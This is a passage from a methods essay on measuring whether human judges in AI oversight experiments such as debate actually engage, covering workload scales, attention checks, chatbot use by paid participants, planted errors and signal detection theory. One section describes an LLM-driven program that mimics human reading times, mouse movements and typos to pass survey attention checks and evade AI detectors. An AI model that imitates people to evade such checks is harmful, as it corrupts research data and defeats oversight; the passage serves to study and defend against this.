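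Even so, Babaei and colleagues think that researchers who use the questionnaire to measure workload should calculate the overall score. Hart and Staveland chose the items partly because they correlated with overall workload, so no single item can stand in for it. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo add that researchers who analyse the six items separately run more statistical tests and have to correct for this. They also think that researchers who change the questionnaire, for example by ignoring physical demand, can no longer compare their results with earlier studies.

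One advantage of the NASA-TLX is that its scores can be compared across studies. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, and another in which people who did nothing but wait scored 12 and 15. An average of 15 from judges who are supposed to be reading debates would therefore look suspicious. Hart, who helped develop the questionnaire, says it reliably detects changes that matter to experimenters, and that its separate items are valuable because they show where a problem comes from. She also admits that when ratings don't change, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed something or there was nothing to find. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* argues more modestly that such scales are useful if they predict something, whether or not "workload" really exists.

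Most of this dispute is about how best to measure workload. The overall score is the wrong measure of engagement, even if the arithmetic is sound, because Ana and Ben get the same score. An experimenter who wants to compare a protocol with published studies can give judges the full questionnaire after a block of cases and report the six items as well as the total. An experimenter who only needs to know about effort can ask just about effort, and should call the result an effort rating rather than a NASA-TLX score.

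### When to ask

NASA's manual lets researchers collect ratings during a task, after each part of it or at the end. It cites two simulation studies in which people gave similar ratings during the task and later, while watching a replay. Judges who rate a whole session from memory have no replay to help them. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock warn that moments of unusually high workload can dominate a later rating, so a judge who looks back on 40 cases may mostly be rating the few most demanding ones. A rating for the whole session also can't show which decisions the judge engaged with.

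It is better to ask judges about workload right after they decide, before telling them whether they were right. *Dissociations among measures of mental workload* reports an experiment in which workload ratings rose when people were told they were further from their goal, although their performance did not follow the same pattern. The items about the task tracked performance, while the items about the person changed with the feedback. A judge who has just learned that their answer was wrong may likewise change their rating of how hard the case felt.

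Asking often takes a lot of time. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's small study, people took a median of 81 seconds to complete the raw version and 156 seconds to complete the full one, which they also found more frustrating. At 81 seconds each time, answering the six raw items after each of 40 cases would add 54 minutes. Judges would speed up with practice, but they might also start clicking through the questionnaire. Researchers can save time by asking fewer questions and asking them after only a random quarter of the cases. The questions may also make judges more careful by suggesting that somebody is interested in their effort. To measure this effect, researchers can leave the questions out for a random group of judges and compare the two groups' accuracy and time.

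### What judges won't or can't report

Paid judges have a reason to look diligent, especially if they think admitting to low effort could lose them money or future work. Researchers can promise that self-ratings won't affect pay, and keep that promise, but some judges will still overstate their effort.

Judges who answer honestly can also be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Some had done so deliberately, but others noticed only when something went wrong. One said that discovering a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". In the team's later programming experiment, participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects.

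A report of low effort is usually more believable than a report of high effort, because few judges gain anything by understating their work. The share of decisions on which judges admit they barely tried is a rough minimum for how often they disengaged, unless the cases were so easy that little effort was enough.

### Comparing judges with themselves

People also use scales differently. Suppose one judge's effort ratings average 75 and another's average 35. On the same case, the first judge gives a rating of 60 and the second gives 45. The first judge's rating is higher, but it is 15 points below that judge's average, while the second judge's rating is 10 points above theirs. Subtracting each judge's own average removes some of the difference in how people use the scale. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock point out that researchers routinely compare heart rate with the person's resting rate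 but rarely make a similar adjustment to workload ratings.

*A Multilevel Approach to Relating Subjective Workload to Performance* criticises studies that mix differences within a person with differences between people. Judges who report more effort can be less accurate than other judges, even if each judge is more accurate on the cases where they try harder. For example, a judge who finds the task hard may report an average effort of 80 and get 60% of cases right, while a more able judge reports 50 and gets 85% right. Because a judge's ratings only rank their own cases by effort, a simple analysis would compare each judge's accuracy on their higher-effort and lower-effort cases, then average the difference across judges. The analysis also has to account for case difficulty, since judges may try hardest on the cases they are most likely to get wrong.

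This approach misses a judge who never tries, because that judge's ratings are always low and so never fall below the judge's own average. It also can't compare protocols when each judge uses only one. Judges who see only long debates may treat them as normal and rate their effort accordingly. Hart recommends giving people shared experiences or instructions to anchor their ratings. In an oversight experiment, everyone could start by rating the same two practice cases, one easy and one hard.

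### Four questions for each case

A short set of questions can distinguish effort from the things people confuse with it. The questions below are worded for a debate, and researchers should pilot them before relying on them.

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | How much mental effort did you put into this case? | 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high) |
| Difficulty | How hard would it be for a careful person to tell which answer is right? | 1 (very easy) to 9 (very hard), or "I didn't look closely enough to say" |
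| Understanding | How well did you understand the debaters' arguments? | 1 (not at all) to 9 (completely) |
| Thoroughness | How many of the claims behind your answer did you check against the quotations? | None, some, most or all |

A sentence above the questions could make judges more willing to give low ratings: "Some cases take less work than others, and your answers here won't affect your pay." The difficulty question mentions a careful person so that a judge who gave up can still say the case was hard. The thoroughness question is about a particular action because "How thorough were you?" encourages a flattering answer. With other protocols, this question should name whatever checking the judge could have done.

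A judge who answers 2 for effort and 7 for difficulty suggests someone who gave up, while one who answers 8 for effort and 3 for understanding was probably confused. But a judge who thinks the task is to pick the more eloquent debater may report perfect understanding, so researchers should test for that misunderstanding with a quiz instead.

Low ratings for both effort and difficulty are the hardest pattern to interpret. In the Teena debate, a judge who stopped reading at the genuine quotation about isotopes could honestly report that the case was easy. If most other judges rated its difficulty at 7 or 8, a judge who put in little effort and rated it 2 probably missed the dinner scene.

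## Survey methods for detecting careless answers

Survey researchers can't rely on people to admit that they skipped the reading, and most survey questions have no right answer to check against. To spot careless answers, researchers instead look for suspicious patterns in people's answers and add questions that anyone who is reading should get right. Oversight experimenters have borrowed several of these methods, although a survey question takes seconds to answer and judging a debate can take many minutes.

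### Why people satisfice

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick set out the standard theory in 1991. To answer a question well, people have to understand it, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement, and match it to one of the answers offered. When this takes too much effort, they may satisfice, Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. Some people go through all the steps carelessly and choose the first answer that seems reasonable. Others skip the search and the judgement, and agree with every statement or pick at random. Rettig and Blom (2024) point out that people who never read the question can't carry out any of the later steps, so their answers are meaningless.

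According to Krosnick, people are more likely to satisfice when a task is difficult, and less likely when they are able and motivated. This fits the school tests in which students guessed rapidly more often on hard questions. A protocol that makes a buried quotation easier to find could therefore raise accuracy in two ways, by making the case easier and by encouraging more judges to try.

### Patterns in the answers

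*Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* describes response time as perhaps the most widely used sign of carelessness. Long runs of identical answers are another sign. Researchers also look for contradictions, such as agreeing with both "I enjoy hard problems" and "I avoid hard problems".

Meade and Craig (2012) applied several of these measures to 386 undergraduates who had filled in a long questionnaire for course credit, and classed about 10–12% of them as careless. Some careless students answered at random and others followed a pattern, and each group required different measures to detect. Checking for long runs of identical answers, for example, finds someone who answers "agree" all the way down a page but usually misses someone who clicks at random.

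These signs work best when people answer dozens of similar questions. If a judge decides four two-answer cases and the software shuffles which answer appears on the left, a careful judge who gets all four right has a one in eight chance of choosing the same side every time. With 20 cases, the chance falls to about one in 500,000, so a run that long would be strong evidence of careless clicking. But runs don't reveal deference to the AI, because the AI's answer also moves from side to side.

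Contradictions are also rare in oversight experiments because judges seldom answer the same question twice. A judge may choose answer A and then give it a probability of 20%, but this could be a slip. Recchia and colleagues found four apparent slips in their transcripts.

Researchers who measure inconsistency may misread it as carelessness. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of ratings of AI outputs. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers argue that some inconsistent answers come from people who have no real opinion, and others from people who form one on the spot. A judge who finds both sides of a debate equally convincing may likewise change answers despite thinking hard.

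### Five kinds of inserted check

Patterns in the answers are often ambiguous, so many researchers add questions to test attention. The last two examples below are adapted to a debate experiment.

| Check | Example | What a pass requires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional manipulation check | A question about favourite sports, with instructions to ignore the list and click the title | Reading the instructions to the end |
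| Instructed-response item | "Please select four for this item" | Reading one line |
| Bogus item | "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" | Reading one line and rejecting it |
| Comprehension question | "Should you pick the answer that fits the story, or the debater who argues better?" | Understanding the task |
| Mock vignette | A short practice debate, followed by "Which debater quoted the mother?" | Reading and remembering a passage |

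Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced the check in the first row. They gave a paper version to three groups of students. Of the 87 who had no plans to study psychology, 28.7% failed, compared with 17.5% of the 336 who were considering a psychology major or minor and 14.0% of the 57 who had no such plans but worked under supervision. Interest and supervision both seemed to reduce failures, as Krosnick's theory would predict.

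The researchers then tested whether people who failed the check had also missed details elsewhere. They asked 213 people at New York University how much they would pay for a cold soda on a hot beach. Half read that the soda came from a fancy resort, and the others read that it came from a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people would pay more at the resort, but someone who skimmed the story could easily miss the few words that differed. The researchers found no effect of the soda's source across the whole sample. Among the 54% who passed the check, people offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered slightly less for the resort's soda, but that difference could have been chance.

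The study is a good demonstration that careless readers can hide an effect, though it is weaker than it first appears. The direct test of whether the effect differed between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the answers of people who failed varied greatly. The study also gives oversight experimenters another reason to be cautious about self-reports, because people who failed finished faster, in 153 seconds rather than 191, but rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9, almost the same as the 5.6 of those who passed.

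Instructed-response items are shorter and easier to hide in a list of ordinary questions. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* found that people who failed them were also more likely to give identical answers, rush, skip questions and contradict themselves. Some researchers disguise the purpose of these items, as in an example from *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) that asks people to select "Slightly disagree" to help confirm that their computer is working. The same paper found that 42% of 139 articles in a leading social psychology journal in 2019 used attention checks to exclude people.

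Comprehension questions can test whether judges understand the task or the material. Questions about the task are especially useful in oversight experiments because they identify judges who are trying hard to do the wrong thing and would pass any test of attention, like those in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study who picked whichever answer sounded more correct. When a judge gets a comprehension question wrong, the best response is to explain the task again.

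Questions about the material are closer to what a judge has to read, but the protocol can affect the scores if judges answer them afterward. A debate may make the material easier to remember than a monologue would, so the two groups' scores could differ even if they tried equally hard. Mock vignettes avoid this because everyone reads the same practice passage and answers factual questions about it before the experiment begins. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* recommends them for survey experiments, where inattention makes a treatment's effect look smaller. A practice debate of 150 words would test the skill that judges need, but it would show only how attentive they were at the start.

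### How many checks to use

The share of people who fail an attention check depends heavily on the check. When the polling company Morning Consult put many different attention checks into one survey, failure rates ranged from under 1% to well over 50%. Readers can therefore learn little about the judges from a report that 5% of them failed an attention check, unless they can see the check.

A single check is also a poor test of any individual, even if it usually works. Suppose 5% of participants are inattentive, and a check catches 70% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of attentive participants. Out of 1,000 participants, it would flag 35 of the 50 who are inattentive and about 48 of the 950 who are attentive, so only 42% of those flagged would be inattentive. If 12% of participants were inattentive, the top of the range that Meade and Craig reported, that figure would rise to 66%.

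Additional checks help a great deal if their errors are unrelated. If researchers used two of these checks and flagged only people who failed both, about 91% of those flagged would be inattentive, but the rule would miss just over half of the inattentive participants. If they used four checks and flagged anyone who failed at least two, they would catch 92% of the inattentive participants, and 77% of those flagged would be inattentive.

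The political scientist Adam Berinsky and colleagues recommended in 2014 that researchers use several attention checks and report results at different levels of attention. In 2021 they found that four checks were enough to identify inattentive respondents. An oversight experiment with only four cases could hardly include four checks without the judges noticing, and even a longer experiment would face the problem that errors are sometimes related.

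### Attentive people who fail

Some people fail a check because they interpret it differently from the person who wrote it. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people explain their answers aloud and found that they sometimes had valid reasons for answers that researchers would count as careless. This happened much more often with some items than others, and items that researchers had developed as attention checks worked better than ones made up for a particular study. CloudResearch, a company that recruits research participants, suggests that someone may agree with "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" because they notice "paid biweekly" and that is when their salary arrives.

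Some people who fail attention checks understand the instruction and ignore it. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (Silber et al., 2022) found that 61% of the people who failed an instructed-response item seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying. More people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check.

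Someone who objects to one check will probably object to the next, so adding checks may flag the same irritated person several times. The four-check rule would then be less accurate than calculated above. Paid judges have more to lose by refusing, but they may still resent a trick question in the middle of a demanding task. A sentence such as "We include a few simple questions to confirm that the pages are displaying and people are reading them" is easy to add and could make judges less likely to object.

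### When a check changes behaviour

An attention check also tells participants that somebody is watching for carelessness. In experiments by Hauser and Schwarz (2015), people who had just completed an instructional manipulation check spent longer on a reasoning task and relied less on intuition. The effect was the same for people who had seen such checks before, according to Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*

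Kung and colleagues tested whether checks also alter answers to an ordinary questionnaire. In two experiments with 816 people in total, they asked about behaviour at work, with and without a check. On a seven-point scale, average scores were 5.64 with instructed-response items and 5.54 without them, and 5.33 with an instructional manipulation check and 5.29 without one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the checks didn't seem to change how people understood the questions. Hauser and colleagues (2016) likewise found no difference between showing a check before and after survey questions whose answers are known to depend on context.

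These results are compatible, since extra thought may change the answer to a puzzle more than it changes a description of how someone behaves at work. Judging a debate is closer to solving the puzzle, so oversight experimenters should expect checks to make some judges more careful. Oppenheimer and colleagues used this effect deliberately in a second experiment, where they put the check first and made the 50 people who failed it retry until they passed. Those people then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. The experiment had no comparison group that failed and continued without retrying, so it can't show how much of this was due to the retry.

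Giving both groups the same checks keeps the comparison fair at the start, but the checks can still affect the result. If judges would otherwise have skimmed a long consultancy but read a lively debate carefully, a warning that someone is checking will help the consultancy group more, which will shrink the measured gap between the protocols. As with questions about effort, leaving the checks out for a random group of judges would show how much they change the result.

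### What a pass shows

A judge who selects "four" when told to has read a line of about six words. The judge may still stop reading the Teena debate after the opening arguments, because the check doesn't require comparing two claims.

Researchers make attention checks easy so that a failure probably means the person wasn't paying attention, but this also makes the checks easy to pass without much effort. Krosnick argues that people satisfice most when a task is hard. Judges who read every instruction may therefore still satisfice on the difficult cases, which are usually the ones an oversight experiment studies. A 98% pass rate on instructed-response items is consistent with an engagement rate, *e*, of 98% or 40%.

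An attention check also measures attention only on the page where it appears. A judge can pass the check and lapse on the next case, or miss it in a brief lapse and judge the remaining cases well. Traps inside the material, such as planted errors, come much closer to testing the work a judge has to do.

### AI systems that pass the checks

All of these checks assume that a human is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program generates a respondent with a particular age, education and income, and stores its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It also imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types its answers one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

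Westwood gave the AI program 20 attention checks, each 300 times, and it made ten errors in 6,000, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed, for example, to have visited the moon, and it could answer a comprehension question about a short story. Some researchers try to expose AI systems by asking for things that few people can do, such as translating a passage into Mandarin. The program declined 97.7% of these requests, much as an ordinary person would.

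Other checks have been better at telling people from AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of people recruited through Prolific passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. But Westwood's program already turned videos into transcripts and still images, so this advantage may not last.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing isolated checks is much easier than operating undetected on a recruitment platform, which verifies identities and follows accounts over time. They also object that Westwood did not release the program's code. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Most usefully for oversight experimenters, they distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help from a program that completes the whole study. A platform may be good at stopping programs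 but do little about a verified person with a chatbot open in another window.

### How often paid participants use AI

Programs that complete whole studies seem rare on most platforms, although the evidence conflicts. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms. Their software flagged 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% from any other platform. The flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than modern AI. Differences between platforms in the quality of human responses were a much larger problem.

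Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a pilot, Prolific's software correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Prolific also paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the software. The pilot used five particular AI systems, so it can't show how well the software would detect a program designed to evade it.

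*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and Gordon's team recruited people with high approval ratings, so neither result disproves the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. Judges with little English would be confused by a long debate even if they were trying.

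The best evidence on people who consult a chatbot comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with the times of 712,930 study submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions. More than two-thirds of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

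People are much less likely to report using AI on a study than to do it. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever done so, and an anonymous method raised the estimate only to 14%. About 63% of those workers used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the 408 whose histories the researchers saw, around 43% of all the workers surveyed would have used it on a study. Some people may have forgotten a minor use, but experimenters can't rely on self-reports.

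The 1% average probably understates the risk in oversight experiments, because judging a debate resembles the work on which workers used ChatGPT. They were more likely to use it on studies that took longer and paid more, and about half of the affected submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, including reading comprehension. The researchers also couldn't see the use of other chatbots, which most of the workers used, although choosing regular ChatGPT users may have made the estimate too high.

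The risk of losing payment does little to deter participants from using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help, including all 60 that Sehgal and colleagues could confirm had broken instructions against using AI.

### Looking for signs of AI help

Studies that look for traces of AI use in a particular survey often find more of it. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and flagged anyone who pasted text or typed too few characters to have written their answer. About 9% apparently hadn't typed the answers they submitted. These people outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. An experimenter who keeps the best performers from a pilot, as Parrish and colleagues did before chatbots were common, could now end up selecting chatbot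 users.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for several signs of suspected AI use in a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who copied at least ten words from the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted text into every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of Prolific participants in the basic version of the survey and 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk.

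Requiring both copying and pasting is sensible because either alone proves little. Almost a third of participants copied or pasted something. In a pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants did so on a single page. Some of their answers were obviously AI-written, but people also copy text to look up words.

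Other signs were less reliable. Suspected AI users switched windows more often than the others, but many of the others also switched often. The suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although this difference could have been chance. A minimum reading time would therefore have missed most of them. Only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They suspect that people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice ones.

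Of the 46 suspected AI users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while almost everyone in the comparison group came from Prolific. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore reflect the platforms rather than the use of AI.

Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, they flagged nobody, compared with four out of 50 without the request. The samples are too small to show that the request worked, but adding one takes little effort. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. The researchers still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless written answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Some workers who could no longer paste an AI's answer may have put in no more effort than before.

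Software that looks only at the text will be of limited use in future. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested existing detectors on answers to three real surveys. The detectors easily recognized text from simple uses of AI, but they did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a whole respondent. Combining several signs of how the agent behaved across the survey improved detection. Single signs are easier to misinterpret. For example, one group of researchers suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets, partly because of patterns in response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's argument that those patterns couldn't establish that bots were present.

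### A judge who pastes the case into a chatbot

A judge might copy the Teena debate into a chatbot, ask which answer is right, and click what it recommends. The judge is then deferring to an AI system outside the experiment, and the judge's score measures how well the chatbot judges debates. It is reasonable to study AI judges, as Kenton and colleagues did deliberately, but the results can't replace evidence about people, because Carro and colleagues found that debate can help people without helping an AI judge.

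In the accuracy formula, *g* becomes the chatbot's accuracy on these cases. Suppose engaged judges are right 65% of the time with either of two protocols, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time. If 20% of decisions in a long debate and 5% in a short consultancy come from the chatbot, and everyone else engages, the debate group will score 70% and the consultancy group about 66%. Debate will appear to raise accuracy by almost four points, when it has only led more judges to use the chatbot. If the hidden story is on the internet, a chatbot with a search tool could also defeat the design of the experiment by finding the text that the experimenters withheld and giving it to the judge.

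Some uses of a chatbot don't have this effect. A judge who asks what a radioisotope is, and then works out which scene each quotation comes from, is engaged with the question. The experimenter needs to know what the judge asked the chatbot for and whether the rules allowed it.

Most of the methods above check for AI-written text, so they poorly suit judges who only click an answer or move a slider. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, about half of the submissions with AI help included answers of this kind, and Prolific's AI-help detector checks only open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin's main rule would also miss a judge who copies the debate and pastes nothing back.

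| How the judge gets help | What the experiment's software might record |
|---|---|
| Copies the debate into a chatbot and clicks its answer | A long passage copied, followed by time in another window |
| Uploads a screenshot | Time in another window |
| Photographs the screen with a phone | A pause with no activity |
| Asks the chatbot to write the reason for the decision too | Pasted text, or too few keystrokes for its length |
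| Lets an AI agent run the browser | Unusual behaviour across the session, unless the agent imitates a person |

Copying the whole transcript is the most useful sign that a judge used outside AI, since few judges would have another reason to do it. The software can record copying without blocking it, so that judges aren't pushed towards taking screenshots, which leave less evidence. Experimenters should tell judges about the recording, as Xu and Malkin did, and say plainly whether judges may use outside AI and why it matters. They can also ask judges about AI use at the end, but a "no" is very weak evidence that a judge didn't use it.

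None of these methods detects a judge who gets help from a phone beside the keyboard. To check for this, the experimenter can randomly assign some judges to work under supervision, either in a laboratory or on a video call that shows the desk. If the supervised judges are much less accurate than the others on the same cases, the others probably had outside help, because supervision normally makes people try harder.

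## Planting known errors among the cases

A planted error is a known mistake that the experimenter puts into the material a judge has to evaluate. Catching a planted false claim in a debate takes the same reading and comparing as catching one that an AI system wrote, whereas a judge can pass an attention check such as "please select four" after reading one line.

Other fields have long tested people this way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe two American examples in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and medical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for people who review the work of AI agents inside AI companies, and report that nobody has published one. The closest precedent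 in oversight experiments is the catch trials in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn debate study, but these used off-topic arguments, which are about the easiest errors for a judge to notice.

### Writing the errors

The experimenter must first decide what kinds of mistake judges should catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on drafts containing company figures, used five kinds of wrong number: one from an old period, a year-to-date total, another company's figure, one with swapped digits and one calculated from the wrong numerator. A list like this lets other researchers write comparable errors and makes it easy to tell whether a reviewer objected to the planted mistake or to something else.

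The result can depend on which kinds of error are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may also find omissions hard to catch, since a missing fact leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. An experiment that plants only false statements therefore can't show whether judges notice what a single AI adviser has left out.

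The errors should also vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied the difficulty of errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers, and almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The hypothetical errors below show how an experimenter could grade mistakes by difficulty in the Teena debate, where the judge has to find each error in the transcript.

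| Difficulty | Planted error | What finding it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A debater says that Eddie is speaking, but the quotation names Teena's mother as the speaker | Reading the claim and the quotation |
| Medium | A debater says that a conversation happens on the hike, but the quotation mentions the dinner table | Comparing a detail in the claim with one in the quotation |
| Hard | The quotation mentions no place, but another quotation two rounds earlier puts the same conversation at dinner | Remembering and comparing two rounds |

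The remaining cases need checking too, because a judge who spots a mistake the experimenter missed will seem to have objected to a sound case. Mistakes can go unnoticed even in expert material. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated educational videos, one of which placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but an AI judge found the mistake.

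The next step is a pilot in which well-paid judges work under supervision, know that any case may contain an error, and must point out any error they find. The experimenter should drop errors that these judges usually miss or dispute. Dong and colleagues had an AI system score each video on ten qualities, then changed 34 of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They discarded eight changes because the experts' ratings showed no clear consensus or spotting the error required outside knowledge.

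Researchers can also use the catch rate from the pilot to estimate the engagement rate, *e*. Suppose attentive pilot judges catch 95% of the easy errors, judges in the experiment catch 76%, and disengaged judges catch none. Then *e* is 0.76/0.95, or 0.8, on the cases with easy errors. If disengaged judges sometimes object at random, the true rate is lower than 0.8.

If the experimenter plants an error in Debater B's opening argument before Debater A replies, Debater A may point it out. A consultancy has nobody to do this, so judges would catch more errors in the debate even if both groups read equally carefully. An experimenter who wants to compare engagement can avoid this problem by generating the full transcripts first and then inserting errors that no other speaker mentions. If the goal is instead to compare how well the protocols expose errors, the experimenter should let Debater A respond.

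### Hits and false alarms

A judge who objects to every case will catch every planted error. Researchers therefore need both the hit rate *H*, the share of flawed cases the judge objects to, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound cases the judge objects to. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that called every sentence a mistake could have scored well.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each case gives the judge an impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed cases look worse on average, but the impressions from flawed and sound cases form two overlapping bell curves. The judge objects whenever the impression passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

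*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The criterion, *c*, shows where the judge puts the cut-off:

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A criterion of zero puts the cut-off halfway between the curves. A judge with a positive criterion is reluctant to object, and one with a negative criterion objects readily.

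Consider two judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.28 | −0.52 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Criterion, *c* | +0.51 | −0.26 |

Judge B catches far more errors than Judge A, mainly because Judge B needs less evidence to object. The two are almost equally good at telling flawed cases from sound ones. Accuracy alone would obscure this, because it depends on what share of the cases contain errors. If half do, Judge A is right 75% of the time and Judge B 77.5%. If one in ten does, Judge A is right 87% of the time and Judge B 71.5%.

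Disengagement can change both sensitivity and criterion. Suppose Judge B starts accepting half the cases without reading them. The hit rate falls to 42.5% and the false-alarm rate to 15%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.85 and a criterion of +0.61. An analyst might wrongly conclude that Judge B had become less able and more cautious. Like a single accuracy figure, *d*′ reflects both engagement and skill.

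Signal detection theory can also help detect deference. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, ask how an organization could tell whether its staff can still find errors when an automated checker fails. They propose planting errors in otherwise verified cases, then testing people with the checker, people without it, and the checker alone on the same cases. If the person and the checker contribute independent evidence, the square of their combined sensitivity (*d*′) should equal the sum of their squared individual sensitivities. In the paper's numerical example, people have a *d*′ of 1.645 without the checker, and the checker has a *d*′ of 2.5. Together they should reach √(1.645² + 2.5²), or about 2.99.

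People who copied the checker every time would score 2.5. A result below 2.99 could therefore mean that people are deferring to the checker, or that they and the checker rely on the same evidence. A checker that reports only pass or fail will also cause some shortfall, because it doesn't give a probability. An oversight experimenter could run the same comparison with an AI adviser that gives a probability for each case. The proposal is still untested, and the illustration comes from a simulation.

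### How many errors a test needs

If a judge catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. Even the difference between this judge and one who catches 17 of 20 could be due to chance.

The uncertainty in *d*′ is even larger because *d*′ also depends on the false-alarm rate. With 20 flawed cases and 20 sound ones, Judge A's sensitivity of 1.53 has a standard error of almost 0.5, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.6 and 2.5. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases of each kind reduce the standard error to about 0.25 for someone with 50% hits and 5% false alarms. Increasing the sound cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rare false alarms. A judge with no false alarms has an infinite *d*′, so analysts usually add half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case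 to each total.

Few judges will do 200 cases if each takes ten minutes. Planted errors are therefore much better for comparing groups than for rating individuals. If 50 judges each see four errors and together catch 120 of the 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar and all the judges may see the same few errors.

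### Golden questions for people who rate AI answers

Companies that pay people to compare AI answers often mix in golden questions, which look like ordinary items but have known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good golden question has a nearly certain answer and the same format as the items around it. A wrong response is little evidence of low effort if thoughtful people disagree about the answer. And if the format differs, people can recognize the golden questions and try hard only on those.

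The researchers compared golden questions with instructed-response items on Prolific. Ninety people each judged nine pairs of AI answers, choosing the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were test items that decided whether the person earned a bonus. For half the participants, the test items were golden questions, pairs for which an AI model was almost certain which answer was safer. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular answer.

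| Test items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, among people who passed | Accuracy among people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed-response items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

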